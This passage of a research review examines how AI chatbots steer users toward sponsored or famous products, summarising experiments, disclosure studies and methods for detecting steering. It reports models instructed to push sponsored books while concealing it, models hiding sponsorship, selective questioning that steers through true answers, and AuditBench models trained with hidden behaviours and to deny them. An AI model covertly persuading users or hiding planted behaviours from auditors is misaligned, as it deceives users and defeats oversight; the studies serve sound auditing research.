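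Detection requires a study that asks real users whether they noticed any promotion and, if so, of what. The second question matters because people can notice a product without recognising it as an advertisement. In the Michigan experiment, Tang and colleagues found that between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the chatbot's replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Only 35% felt able to tell when a chatbot was serving an advertisement.

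### Steering with true sentences

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to compare two savings accounts. The chatbot replies that Bank A charges no monthly fee, has a popular app and takes five minutes to join. It adds that Bank B also offers an account, although some of its customers complain about long waits on the phone. All of this is true, but the reply omits that Bank B pays 4% interest while Bank A pays 3%, that Bank B charges no fee either, and that Bank A's customers complain about phone waits just as often. On savings of $10,000, a user who chose Bank A would earn $100 less a year.

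A fact-checker who checked each sentence of this invented reply would find no error. To find the steering, a tester would list the facts that matter, such as interest, fees and service, and record which bank the reply gives each one for. It gives the fee only for Bank A, the complaints only for Bank B, and the interest rate for neither. Order matters too, because a reader who has already settled on Bank A may skim the sentence about Bank B.

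### The book-choice experiments

The two preregistered experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured both influence and detection in the same people. Francesco Salvi and two colleagues at Princeton recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States in January and February 2026. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. (The team later had to pay out the price of the book instead, but nobody knew this when choosing.)

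The software randomly marked a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored. Participants then shopped under one of five conditions:

- **Search with placement.** A conventional search page listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot showed five books at a time in a row, with the sponsored one first. All the books had their original catalogue descriptions.
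- **Chat with persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the system prompt told the model to push users strongly toward the sponsored book and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- **Persuasion with labels.** The model still pushed the sponsored books, but the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Subtle persuasion.** The system prompt told the model to persuade so discreetly that participants would not notice any bias.

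The software also picked one of five models at random to run each participant's chatbot: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

Random sponsorship rules out quality as an explanation. Let q(i) be the probability that a person would choose book i if nothing promoted it. Each book has a one in five chance of being the sponsored one, whatever its quality, so without any influence

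P(choosing a sponsored book) = sum over all books of q(i) × 1/5 = 1/5

This holds even if everyone has the same favourite, because the favourite is sponsored only 20% of the time, so a rate well above that must come from the promotion. In a real shop, publishers with better books might buy more advertising, and a high rate could then partly reflect the quality of the books.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing, in points |
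|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

The share of people who chose a sponsored book rose from 22.4% on the search page to 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. With a chatbot that only placed sponsored books first, the share was 26.8%, so most of the increase came from the instruction to persuade and little from the chat format. No two models differed significantly within any condition, though each had only about 80 participants per condition.

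The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books the system had seemed to favour. Detection accuracy is the share of those picks that were really sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. In the persuasion condition, 22.3% reported bias, and their picks were right 80.1% of the time. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias, but their picks were right only 24.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Some people evidently suspect any shopping site, so counting only reports of bias would overstate how many users had spotted the promotion.

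The paper describes the subtle chatbot's influence as nearly invisible because detection accuracy fell below 10%. But this chatbot also steered users less, raising the choice of sponsored books about 21 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, compared with 41 points for the openly enthusiastic chatbot. Both influence and detection roughly halved, so the subtle chatbot seems to have escaped notice largely by persuading less. The researchers' analysis of the wording supports this, as differences in tactics and style accounted for over 90% of the gap between the two conditions.

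### Faint praise for the other books

In the persuasion condition, the models also described sponsored books differently from the others. They used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often and tied them to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. They gave the other books caveats or warnings 55 points more often and flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

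False praise, such as an invented award, was only 3 points more common for sponsored books. Claims that the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute, such as a book's cultural importance, were 43 points more common. Checking for false statements would therefore have caught very little of the steering.

Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had attached caveats to its rivals or described them flatly. Both tactics predicted the choice better than any form of praise. This is a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation, and a hesitant reader may have prompted more caveats. People also found flat description the hardest tactic to label consistently, so testers may have trouble measuring it even though it closely tracked the outcome.

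### Book or cash

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take a dollar. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book at least as often as the others. The differences were not statistically significant, but the intervals rule out a drop of more than about 5 points compared with the search page. Participants in every condition were also about equally confident that the book suited them. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine conviction. This evidence is fairly weak, since around two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where books averaged $7.40, and nobody had read the book yet.

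The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the persuasion condition, 26 people gave up their book for the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept it, and 5 switched from the dollar to the book. In the search page condition, 10 people gave up their book, about one in thirteen of those who had kept it.

Someone who judges steering by how much it harms the user would find little to object to here, because most people were content with the book they got and stayed content after learning the truth. Someone who objects to hidden influence itself would answer that a minority changed their minds after the debriefing even though the book was the same, so they had decided without a fact that mattered to them.

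### Ratings that favour the less visible ad

Companies often judge chatbots by asking people which answer they prefer, but such ratings can miss steering entirely. In the book experiments, participants rated their overall experience at 4.16 out of 5 with both the persuasive chatbot and the one that only placed sponsored books first, even though the persuasive chatbot sold sponsored books to more than twice as many people.

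*LLMAdBench* provides evidence that preference ratings can favour advertisements that are harder to notice. The researchers made four versions of each of 258 conversations, placing an advertisement before, early in, late in or after the chatbot's otherwise unchanged answer. Raters compared the versions in pairs, once with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and once without the label. The researchers converted these comparisons into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so 0.25 for every position would mean no preference.

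| Position of the ad | Easy to notice, no label | Trustworthy and not manipulative, no label | Preferred overall, no label | Easy to notice, labelled | Preferred overall, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

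Raters liked the least noticeable advertisement position best, with or without a label. Without a label, they also judged an advertisement placed late in the answer the most trustworthy and least manipulative. Raters preferred the version with the more noticeable advertisement overall only about three times in ten.

The raters may simply dislike interruptions, and an advertisement at the top delays the answer. They also knew that both versions contained an advertisement, because the researchers asked them to find it. Ordinary users might miss a late, unlabelled advertisement and so have no reason to rate the answer lower. Whatever the raters' motive, a company that tuned its chatbot to win such comparisons would move advertisements to where people notice them least. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the raters' choices better than eight leading models did, so a company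 could automate this tuning.

The benchmark provides limited evidence about steering. The raters never compared a labelled version with an unlabelled one, so the scores can't show whether people prefer hidden advertising. The answer never changed, so the scores also don't show how raters would respond to an advertisement that altered the recommendation. The paper is unclear about how many raters took part, giving 12 in one place and about 30 per labelling condition in another.

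### What a label can do

If hidden influence is the problem, labelling it should help. In the book experiments, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without the warning and "Sponsored" labels and 55.5% with them. This 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so a useful effect remains possible, but more than half of the people given the warning still chose a sponsored book. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, because the researchers tested the labels a few weeks later with new participants.

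Only 39.9% of the people shown labels reported bias. The others may have noticed the labels too, but the survey asked about bias, and someone who sees "Sponsored" beside a book may regard it as ordinary advertising.

Other kinds of warning have produced mixed results. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. But the banner did not reliably make them less sure they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The researchers warn that such labels may give a false sense of protection.

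A more specific disclosure worked better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without any disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling the content as AI-generated made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

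The fuller disclosure may explain why this chatbot lost half of its influence while the labelled bookseller lost little. The tasks also differ, because someone who distrusts a political argument can fall back on an earlier opinion, while the book buyers had mostly the chatbot's descriptions to go on. The researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Even if buyers knew from a label that the chatbot favoured one book, they would not know the good things it had left out about the other four. Labels might work better in a real shop, where people can check other sources.

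A label can matter for consent even if it changes few choices. A patient who learns that a doctor owns shares in a clinic may still follow the doctor's referral there, but has had the chance to refuse. A user who sees a label can ask for unsponsored options or switch to another service. Neither experiment could measure such refusals well, because the book buyers had to choose a book and the British participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation.

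Labels also help outsiders hold companies to account. Researchers can count labelled recommendations, and once a company promises to label paid ones, a regulator can treat a missing label as a breach. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the honesty of a disclosure depends on the company that writes it, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

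Consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A shopper who accepts a "Sponsored" label has agreed to see an advertisement, but may not realise that the chatbot is also talking down the alternatives. In the labelled group, 23 people still gave up their book after the debriefing, almost as many as in the group without labels. The label had evidently left out something important to them.

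A company can only disclose an influence that it knows about. An operator that sells recommendations can name the sponsor, but if a model favours a famous brand because of its training data, the developer has no sponsor to name.

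## Does it matter whether the preference comes from an instruction, a text or training?

An unsponsored preference can look exactly like a paid one. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the same brand of painkiller in 70% of conversations, although three other brands would work just as well. The pharmacy may have asked for this in the system prompt, the chatbot may have looked up a web page that praises the brand, or the model may have learned to favour the brand from years of web marketing in its training data.

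The customer gets the same painkiller wherever the preference comes from. The source matters to whoever has to fix the problem, and to a tester who wants to know what the chatbot would have recommended without the preference. The tester can delete a sentence from the system prompt or a page from the text, but has no such way to remove something the model learned in training.

### The obedience objection

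Gary Leff objected to the flight experiments partly because the researchers told the models which airlines were sponsors and asked them to favour those airlines. In View from the Wing, he concludes that the models were following instructions, which he considers good for safety, and that the test is not evidence that ChatGPT or its rivals are steering the public. If he is right, the bias comes from the company that wrote the prompt.

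A shop assistant who recommends the house brand because the manager said so has no personal bias toward it. Companies need models that follow instructions, and a Toyota dealer's chatbot should be free to talk mostly about Toyotas.

But the dealer's customer knows who runs the chatbot, while the person booking a flight can't see the system prompt. The advice that person gets is steered whether or not the model was following instructions.

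Obedience also does not explain why models respond so differently to the same instruction. In the flight study, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored ticket about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Opus, and Claude was the only model that rarely suggested the payday lenders. Ryan Liu, who worked on the study, told Yashee that older advertising systems simply followed company orders, whereas chatbots have some autonomy in what they say. A prompt that asks a model to "try to guide customers" does not specify how far to go, so the model's training shapes how far it goes.

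It therefore makes sense to measure two things separately. The directional shift in the finished product shows how much the customer is being steered. The shift under one fixed instruction, compared across models, shows how susceptible each model is to such instructions, which is a property of the model.

An operator can get a baseline by deleting the instruction and asking the same questions again. An outsider can sometimes get access to the same model through its developer and ask the questions without any system prompt. This comparison is rougher because it also removes the operator's harmless instructions, such as one to mention only products in stock.

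### Whom the agent works for

A system prompt usually gives the model a role as well as instructions. Wadi and Ma (2026) studied the effect of that role in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?*. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, their experiment varies whom a shopping agent acts for. They found, as their subtitle puts it, that "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders".

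If the role alone can bring out the bias, a tester needs four conditions, with and without the sponsorship for each of two roles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sponsorship adds 20 points to a product's share when the agent works for the shop and 4 points when it works for the buyer. The role would then account for 16 points of the shift, and a test that used only the buyer's role would make the model look almost unaffected by sponsorship. A test that changed the role and the sponsorship together could not separate their effects.

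### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest model spec* explains the order of authority: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the company building on the model, then the user's. That company and the user can override most of the guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets. The same announcement says models should avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. *Our approach to the model spec* adds commitments about how OpenAI uses system messages in its own products and about putting benefit to users ahead of revenue. Those commitments cover OpenAI's conduct, but a pharmacy that builds on the model is a separate operator with its own interest in revenue.

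The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets operators limit or adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against them.

Such a rule is easy to apply to a payday loan but much harder to apply to an instruction to name the house brand among four equally good, equally priced painkillers, because the customer loses nothing on the purchase. Models also don't always behave as their developers intend. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, nearly always hid the sponsorship in the flight study.

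Several proposals would make the operator's interest visible instead of relying on the model to resist it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay neutral among merchants, and that a merchant who wants a sales agent should run a separate one that is openly commercial and clearly disclosed. Sally Hubbard, in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent is working for a company. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) goes further and favours agents that have no obligations to a platform and might run on the user's own hardware. The obedience objection would be much stronger if such proposals were adopted, since users would know whose orders the model was obeying.

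### Text that the model reads

Advertisements, search results and tool descriptions reach the model as text, so a tester who controls the text can remove them. *CAVEAT* (2026) does this in a simulated shop where an AI agent makes purchases. With no commercial pressure, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low setting bought the best product every time. Adding only sponsored placement lowered the rate to 63.3%. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 runs. The shop labelled these slots as sponsored, so the model had the information it needed to discount them.

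This result shows a weakness in the model, because paying for a position doesn't make a product better. It doesn't show a lasting preference for any brand, since another product could benefit from the same position. Whether a reaction to text counts as bias depends on what the text contains. For example, a model should change its recommendation after reading a reliable report of a product recall.

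*Sell Me This Stock* applies the same method to financial advice, replaying 23-turn conversations with eight models, once with clean market data from the model's tools and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, 65–99% of turns contained recommendations that didn't match the risk the client had agreed to take. The quality scores hardly moved, so the change was visible only by comparison with the clean run. One of those scores, NDCG, is a standard measure of how well a ranked list puts relevant items first, and it treats a risky stock and a safe one as equally relevant.

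Outside the laboratory, a tester has to find the promotional text before removing it. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for advertisements in the results that outside tools return to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 101,363 open servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements when queried. The practice is still rare, though the count leaves out servers that require a login.

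The advertisements that do exist are hard to recognise. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 that the researchers checked carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Server operators had inserted at least half of the advertisements themselves, so a tester can't remove them all by blocking a few advertising networks. A standard blocklist for web advertising caught 4.5% of the links. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a machine-readable mark on every paid item, which the user's software could display whatever the model wrote. This mark would also let testers remove the paid items and run the query again. The study measured what reaches the agent but did not test whether it changed any recommendation.

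Sometimes text has an effect only because of what the model learned earlier. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites work by Blankenstein and colleagues in which agents' choices among tools that did the same job depended on each tool's position in the text and on who provided it. Rotating the order cancels the effect of position. The provider's name is also text, but it probably matters because of associations the model learned in training.

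### An instruction passed on as a question

A sponsor's influence can also pass from an instruction into honest text. Li built a small shopping system in which one model asks the customer a question, and a separate recommender receives the products, the question and the answer. Only the first model is told who the sponsor is.

In one of Li's examples, two pairs of headphones have equal battery life. Pair A is much better on one other quality, scoring 9 to B's 4, and pair B is much more comfortable, scoring 10 to A's 4. If B is the sponsor's product, the question that most helps the sponsor is whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares mostly about A's stronger quality, a little about comfort and hardly at all about battery life will truthfully answer "comfort". The recommender then picks B, which is worth 0.525 to this customer on Li's scale, while A is worth 0.760.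 Another customer, for whom comfort does come first, would give the same answer and be well served by B, so an outsider who read the two conversations could not tell them apart.

Li ran 40 test cases with three kinds of question. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases after a neutral question. The rate was still 40% when the questioner knew the platform would gain from the sponsored product but had instructions to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner had explicit instructions to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. Those explicit instructions made 12 customers worse off and none better off.

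The customers and their preferences are artificial, all the cases follow one template, and only the explicit order did any damage, so the experiment gives no evidence that shopping assistants do this without being told to. It does show that in a paired test, the tester has to add or remove the sponsorship at the beginning of the whole system and compare the final outputs. Making that change only in the recommender's own prompt would have missed the influence completely, because it had already entered through the question.

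### Why a prompt cannot switch off training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn text into probabilities. The weights are the same in both halves of a paired test. To see what follows from this, take two options, A and B, and suppose that the log-odds of A, the logarithm of p(A)/p(B), are a simple sum:

log-odds of A = q + m + s × z

Here q is how much better A's description suits the user, m is the preference for A's name that the model learned in training, and s is the effect of a promotion. The value of z is 1 with the promotion and 0 without it. A paired test subtracts q + m from q + m + s, so m cancels out, however large it is, and only s remains. Influences in real models may not add up this simply, but no change to the prompt can give the tester a copy of the model that never learned the preference.

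An instruction to ignore brands doesn't reliably set m to zero either. It adds another influence on the model, which may follow the instruction badly or overdo it. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to be fair and objective, the models replaced the programmer's chosen service more often.

Exchanging the product names gets closer. The tester gives A's description the name B and B's description the name A. The better description now counts against the name A, so its log-odds become −q + m. The average of the two results is m:

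((q + m) + (−q + m)) / 2 = m

Suppose a model picks the name A 80% of the time with the original descriptions and 60% of the time after the exchange. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and their average, 0.90, converts back to 71%. This is how often the model would choose A if the descriptions were equally good. A model with no preference between the names would choose it 50% of the time.

The method needs names that can plausibly be swapped. If a tester gave escitalopram's description to sertraline, the text would be false, and the model might notice. Even with ordinary products, m combines several effects. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) points out that the effect of a brand's name includes everything the model learned about the brand, such as its product range, endorsements and customer opinion. Some of that might be a good reason to choose the brand.

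Developers can also ask a model the same questions before and after a stage of training. If a brand's share rises from 30% to 55% between the two versions, with the same prompts and settings, something in that stage raised it. Preferences the model picked up earlier will be present in both versions. The method is weakest for old marketing on the web, because models learn from web text at the start of training, and there is no earlier version that could give advice.

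Outsiders can instead compare models from different makers. This works well for detecting self-promotion, where each model favours its own maker, as in Dubash and Friedler's audit, but badly for detecting a preference that all the models absorbed from the same web pages. For example, all of them could overrepresent a famous brand to the same degree.

### Planting a preference and looking for it

None of these substitutes comes with a known right answer. Researchers can create one by training a hidden behaviour into a model, then check whether an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14 behaviours. One is subtle self-promotion when the model summarises information, and another is a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Self-promotion is the closest to commercial steering, since none of the 14 is a preference for an outside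 company's product.

The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model either on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained it not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in all. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each one by questioning it at length and then making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

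| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus the model's guesses at what a user would write, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus answers that a helper model had begun | 51.6% |
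| Conversation, plus a change to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the internals helped only sometimes. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. Where the training against confession was stronger, the tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The best methods needed no access to the internals and instead got the model to produce a wide variety of text. However, a customer of a finished chatbot usually can't make it continue raw text or complete an answer that someone else has begun.

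The auditor reliably found self-promotion through ordinary conversation, because the behaviour appears in everyday answers. Behaviours with a narrow trigger were harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. When the auditor could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A preference for a drug that appears only with heart-failure patients might be just as easy to miss.

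It is hard to say whether real preferences would be easier or harder to find. A tester who suspects commercial steering knows what to look for and can count the brands recommended, while the AuditBench auditor had to work out what kind of fault it was looking for. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training for one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops diffusely.

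An audit can also fail because training did not plant the behaviour in the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an untrained control, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and the 95% interval for its lead over the control had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a less strict test, finding that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the untrained model did.

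### Reading the model's stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the cause of a preference sometimes appears there. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* includes a case in which the marketing cue that changed DeepSeek-R1's choice appears in its reasoning. A tester can check such a cue by removing it. If the choice repeatedly changes back, the cue was a cause.

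If the model doesn't mention a cue, that is much weaker evidence, because the cue can still change the probabilities. In the drug study, for example, most of the answers that followed an advertisement did not mention it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested whether an auditing agent could find racial, gender and age biases planted in models that answered clinical questions. The more often a model expressed its bias in words, the more often the auditor found it without access to the model's internals, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Racial bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. If commercial preferences follow the same pattern, audits based on conversation will mostly catch models that express their preferences in words.

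A model's confession isn't proof either. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internals to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditor followed these false leads, which helps explain why it did worse with this tool than with ordinary conversation.

A stated reason can be accurate and still leave out the steering. In Li's headphone example, the recommender could truthfully explain that the customer had put comfort ahead of battery life. A judge model read 20 of the conversations in which the questioner had been told to favour the sponsor. It found the recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in all 20, including five in which the customer ended up noticeably worse off. When the judge also assessed the question, it caught the problem, because all 20 questions had left out the comparison that mattered.

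## Is the favoured option promoted, or preferred for good reasons?

An advertisement can contain information that improves a recommendation. Suppose a patient with depression has trouble swallowing tablets, and an advertisement mentions that one antidepressant also comes as a liquid. If a model uses that information to recommend the drug, a paired test will show a shift toward the promoted option, even though the patient is better off.

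A brand's fame can also be evidence of its quality. Someone choosing between Duracell and a battery they have never heard of knows that many people have bought Duracell and kept buying it. A well-known company also has more to lose from selling a bad product. A model's recommendation of the famous brand may therefore reflect years of customer experience.

An AI's preference for an advertised or famous product can come from what it has learned as well as from steering, so a developer who removed every such preference would remove useful knowledge along with the bias.

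### Facts about one option only

The usual reply is that an advertisement gives facts about only one option. KevinMD's *5 ways drug ads mislead patients on tv* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that if drug companies really wanted to inform the public, they would also mention viable alternatives and perhaps compare costs.

Suppose drugs A and B are equally good, and an advertisement lists four true strengths of A. A reader who simply adds them up will prefer A, but would have preferred B if the advertisement had been for B. A more careful reader would recognise that every drug on the market has some strengths that its maker will advertise, so a list of A's strengths is a weak reason to choose A over B. A's liquid form is a better reason because it meets this patient's need, though the doctor should still check whether B comes as a liquid.

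A model may already know the advertised facts. A tester can find out by asking about them in a separate conversation without the advertisement. If the model already knows that an advertised drug comes as a liquid, the advertisement has only made that fact more prominent. The added prominence can still help a patient who needs a liquid, but it is harder to defend as learning when the fact isn't especially relevant to the patient.

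Fame has a similar weakness, because companies can buy it. The brand study described earlier found that advertising spending had little separate effect. But advertising works partly by making people search for a brand and write about it, so the study's controls for related measures may have removed some of its effect. The audits of brand-name drugs avoid part of this problem because a brand and its generic have the same active ingredient, so the brand's fame is not evidence that its ingredient is better.

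### Famous brands against invented ones

One way to measure how much models rely on fame is to compare a famous product with invented ones. *Incumbent Advantage* does this for skincare, where products of the same type have nearly identical active ingredients and buyers can't easily judge quality before buying. The researchers ran three experiments on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Chinese. They had a model propose brand names, such as PureGlow Essence, and dropped any that had more than 100 Google results or that the three models seemed to recognise.

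In the first experiment, the models initially saw ten products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews, so a model with no preference would pick the real brand 10% of the time. The models picked it in all 670 valid trials.

The researchers then paired one real brand with one invented brand and varied which one had good attributes. The table shows how often the models chose the real brand.

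| | Invented brand is good | Invented brand is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand is good | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Real brand is poor | 3.0% | 96.7% |

Famous brands won nearly every tie but almost never beat a clearly better product. The smallest rating advantage in the experiment raised the invented brand's share from 6.0% to 64.3%, and the researchers estimate that an advantage of 0.075 stars would be enough for it to win half the time.

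That estimate averages over models that behaved very differently. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, GPT-4o-mini recommended it 92% of the time, Gemini 83%, and Claude only 22%. Larger advantages raised Claude's rate to at most about 42.5%.

Using fame to break a tie is defensible, because a shopper who saw two identical listings might sensibly choose the company they knew. But many real products are close to tied, and a tiebreaker that always favours the famous brand would leave an equally good newcomer with no recommendations.

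The paper also reports that brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in how the models ranked products, against 82.4% for attributes such as price and rating. These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied the attributes, which ranged from clearly good to clearly bad. Among products with middling attributes, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of ten on average and the invented brands 5.6, so brand would explain far more of the variation in a market full of such products.

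To check whether the result was limited to skincare, the researchers repeated parts of the first experiment with charging cables and AA batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare. The real brands, Anker and Duracell, again won every valid trial when the listings were identical. Given the smallest rating advantage, an invented battery brand beat Duracell 67.3% of the time, and an invented cable brand beat Anker 43.4% of the time. The researchers argue that a general distrust of unknown names would have made it harder for the invented brands to win, and about equally hard for both products. All the unknown brands in the experiment were invented, so adding real but obscure ones would test this more directly.

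### Hiding and exchanging names

*Toolflation* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents choose among software tools listed under random code names, with only a short description of each. The researchers withheld vendor names and usage counts so that agents could not choose by reputation.

If a brand won 70% of recommendations with its name showing and 40% with it hidden, showing the name would add 30 percentage points. Some of that increase might reflect good reasons to prefer the brand. Hiding names also works poorly for drugs. If the description is detailed enough to choose by, the model can probably recognise the drug, but if it isn't, the model can't use the medical knowledge it needs.

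The tester can keep the names visible and swap the two brands' attributes, then average the log-odds of the results before and after the swap, as described earlier. The skincare figures show how this can fail. The real brand won 95.8% of the time with the better attributes and 3.0% with the worse ones. These rates have log-odds of 3.13 and −3.48, which average to −0.17. That converts back to 46%, which suggests almost no preference between the names. But when both products had good attributes, the models chose the real brand 96.6% of the time.

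The calculation assumes that a name adds the same amount whatever the attributes are. In this experiment, the name mattered mainly when the attributes tied, so swapping very good attributes with very poor ones hid its effect. A tester should therefore swap attributes that differ only slightly, and also include a case where they don't differ at all.

### Claims the model cannot check

The second experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* kept the attributes equal and added marketing text to the invented brand, while the real brand kept a neutral description. Without the marketing text, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

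| Marketing text for the invented brand | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists and a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Popularity and customer results | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning about skin damage | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

This looks partly like good judgement. The models mostly ignored sales pressure and responded to text that resembled evidence. But the researchers had made up the clinical trial, and the models had no way to check it. The claim swayed the models about as much as an extra 0.17 stars. A true claim in the same words would have swayed them just as much, so a tester has to check the claim to tell whether the model was informed or misled.

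Stronger claims, including a partnership with a Stanford laboratory and a 97% recommendation rate among dermatologists, raised the invented brand's share to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini but cut it to 8.8% with Claude. Claude may have recommended the brand less often because the claims looked implausible.

In the third experiment, the models again chose from ten products. The researchers varied how many invented brands made the clinical-trial claim, but the famous brand never made it.

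| Invented brands with the claim | Recommendations for the famous brand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 19.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% |
| 9 | 93.8% |

If a clinical trial is a good reason to prefer a moisturiser, nine products with trials should all beat one without, but the models returned to the one without. The trial claim therefore seems to have worked largely by making one product stand out. It is also possible that the same trial result for nine products looks suspicious, and a sensible reader would stop believing any of them.

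Both explanations imply that a claim tested on one product may help that product much less once its rivals carry the same claim. A full test with equal facts would add the claim to all ten products, including the famous one.

### Praise without facts

A tester can also keep the promotion and remove the facts. Wang (2026) did this in *Advertising to Agents* for tools such as weather services and email senders. AI agents often find such tools in registries, which are public directories where each provider describes its own tool. In each trial, an agent read two listings and had to use one of the tools. The main experiments tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance.

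The praise took four forms: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, expert approval and promises of happy users. Neutral filler evened out the length of the listings, and each pair ran in both orders. With identical listings, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

All four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. A model can't learn much about a weather service from such phrases, so learning is a poor explanation for the 43-point shifts.

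Wang also tested checkable facts, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. These raised a tool's share by 28 points with nano and 40 with mini. They had no clear advantage over a single empty superlative, which raised it by 31 and 39. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a user who asks for tomorrow's weather may not need a finer forecast.

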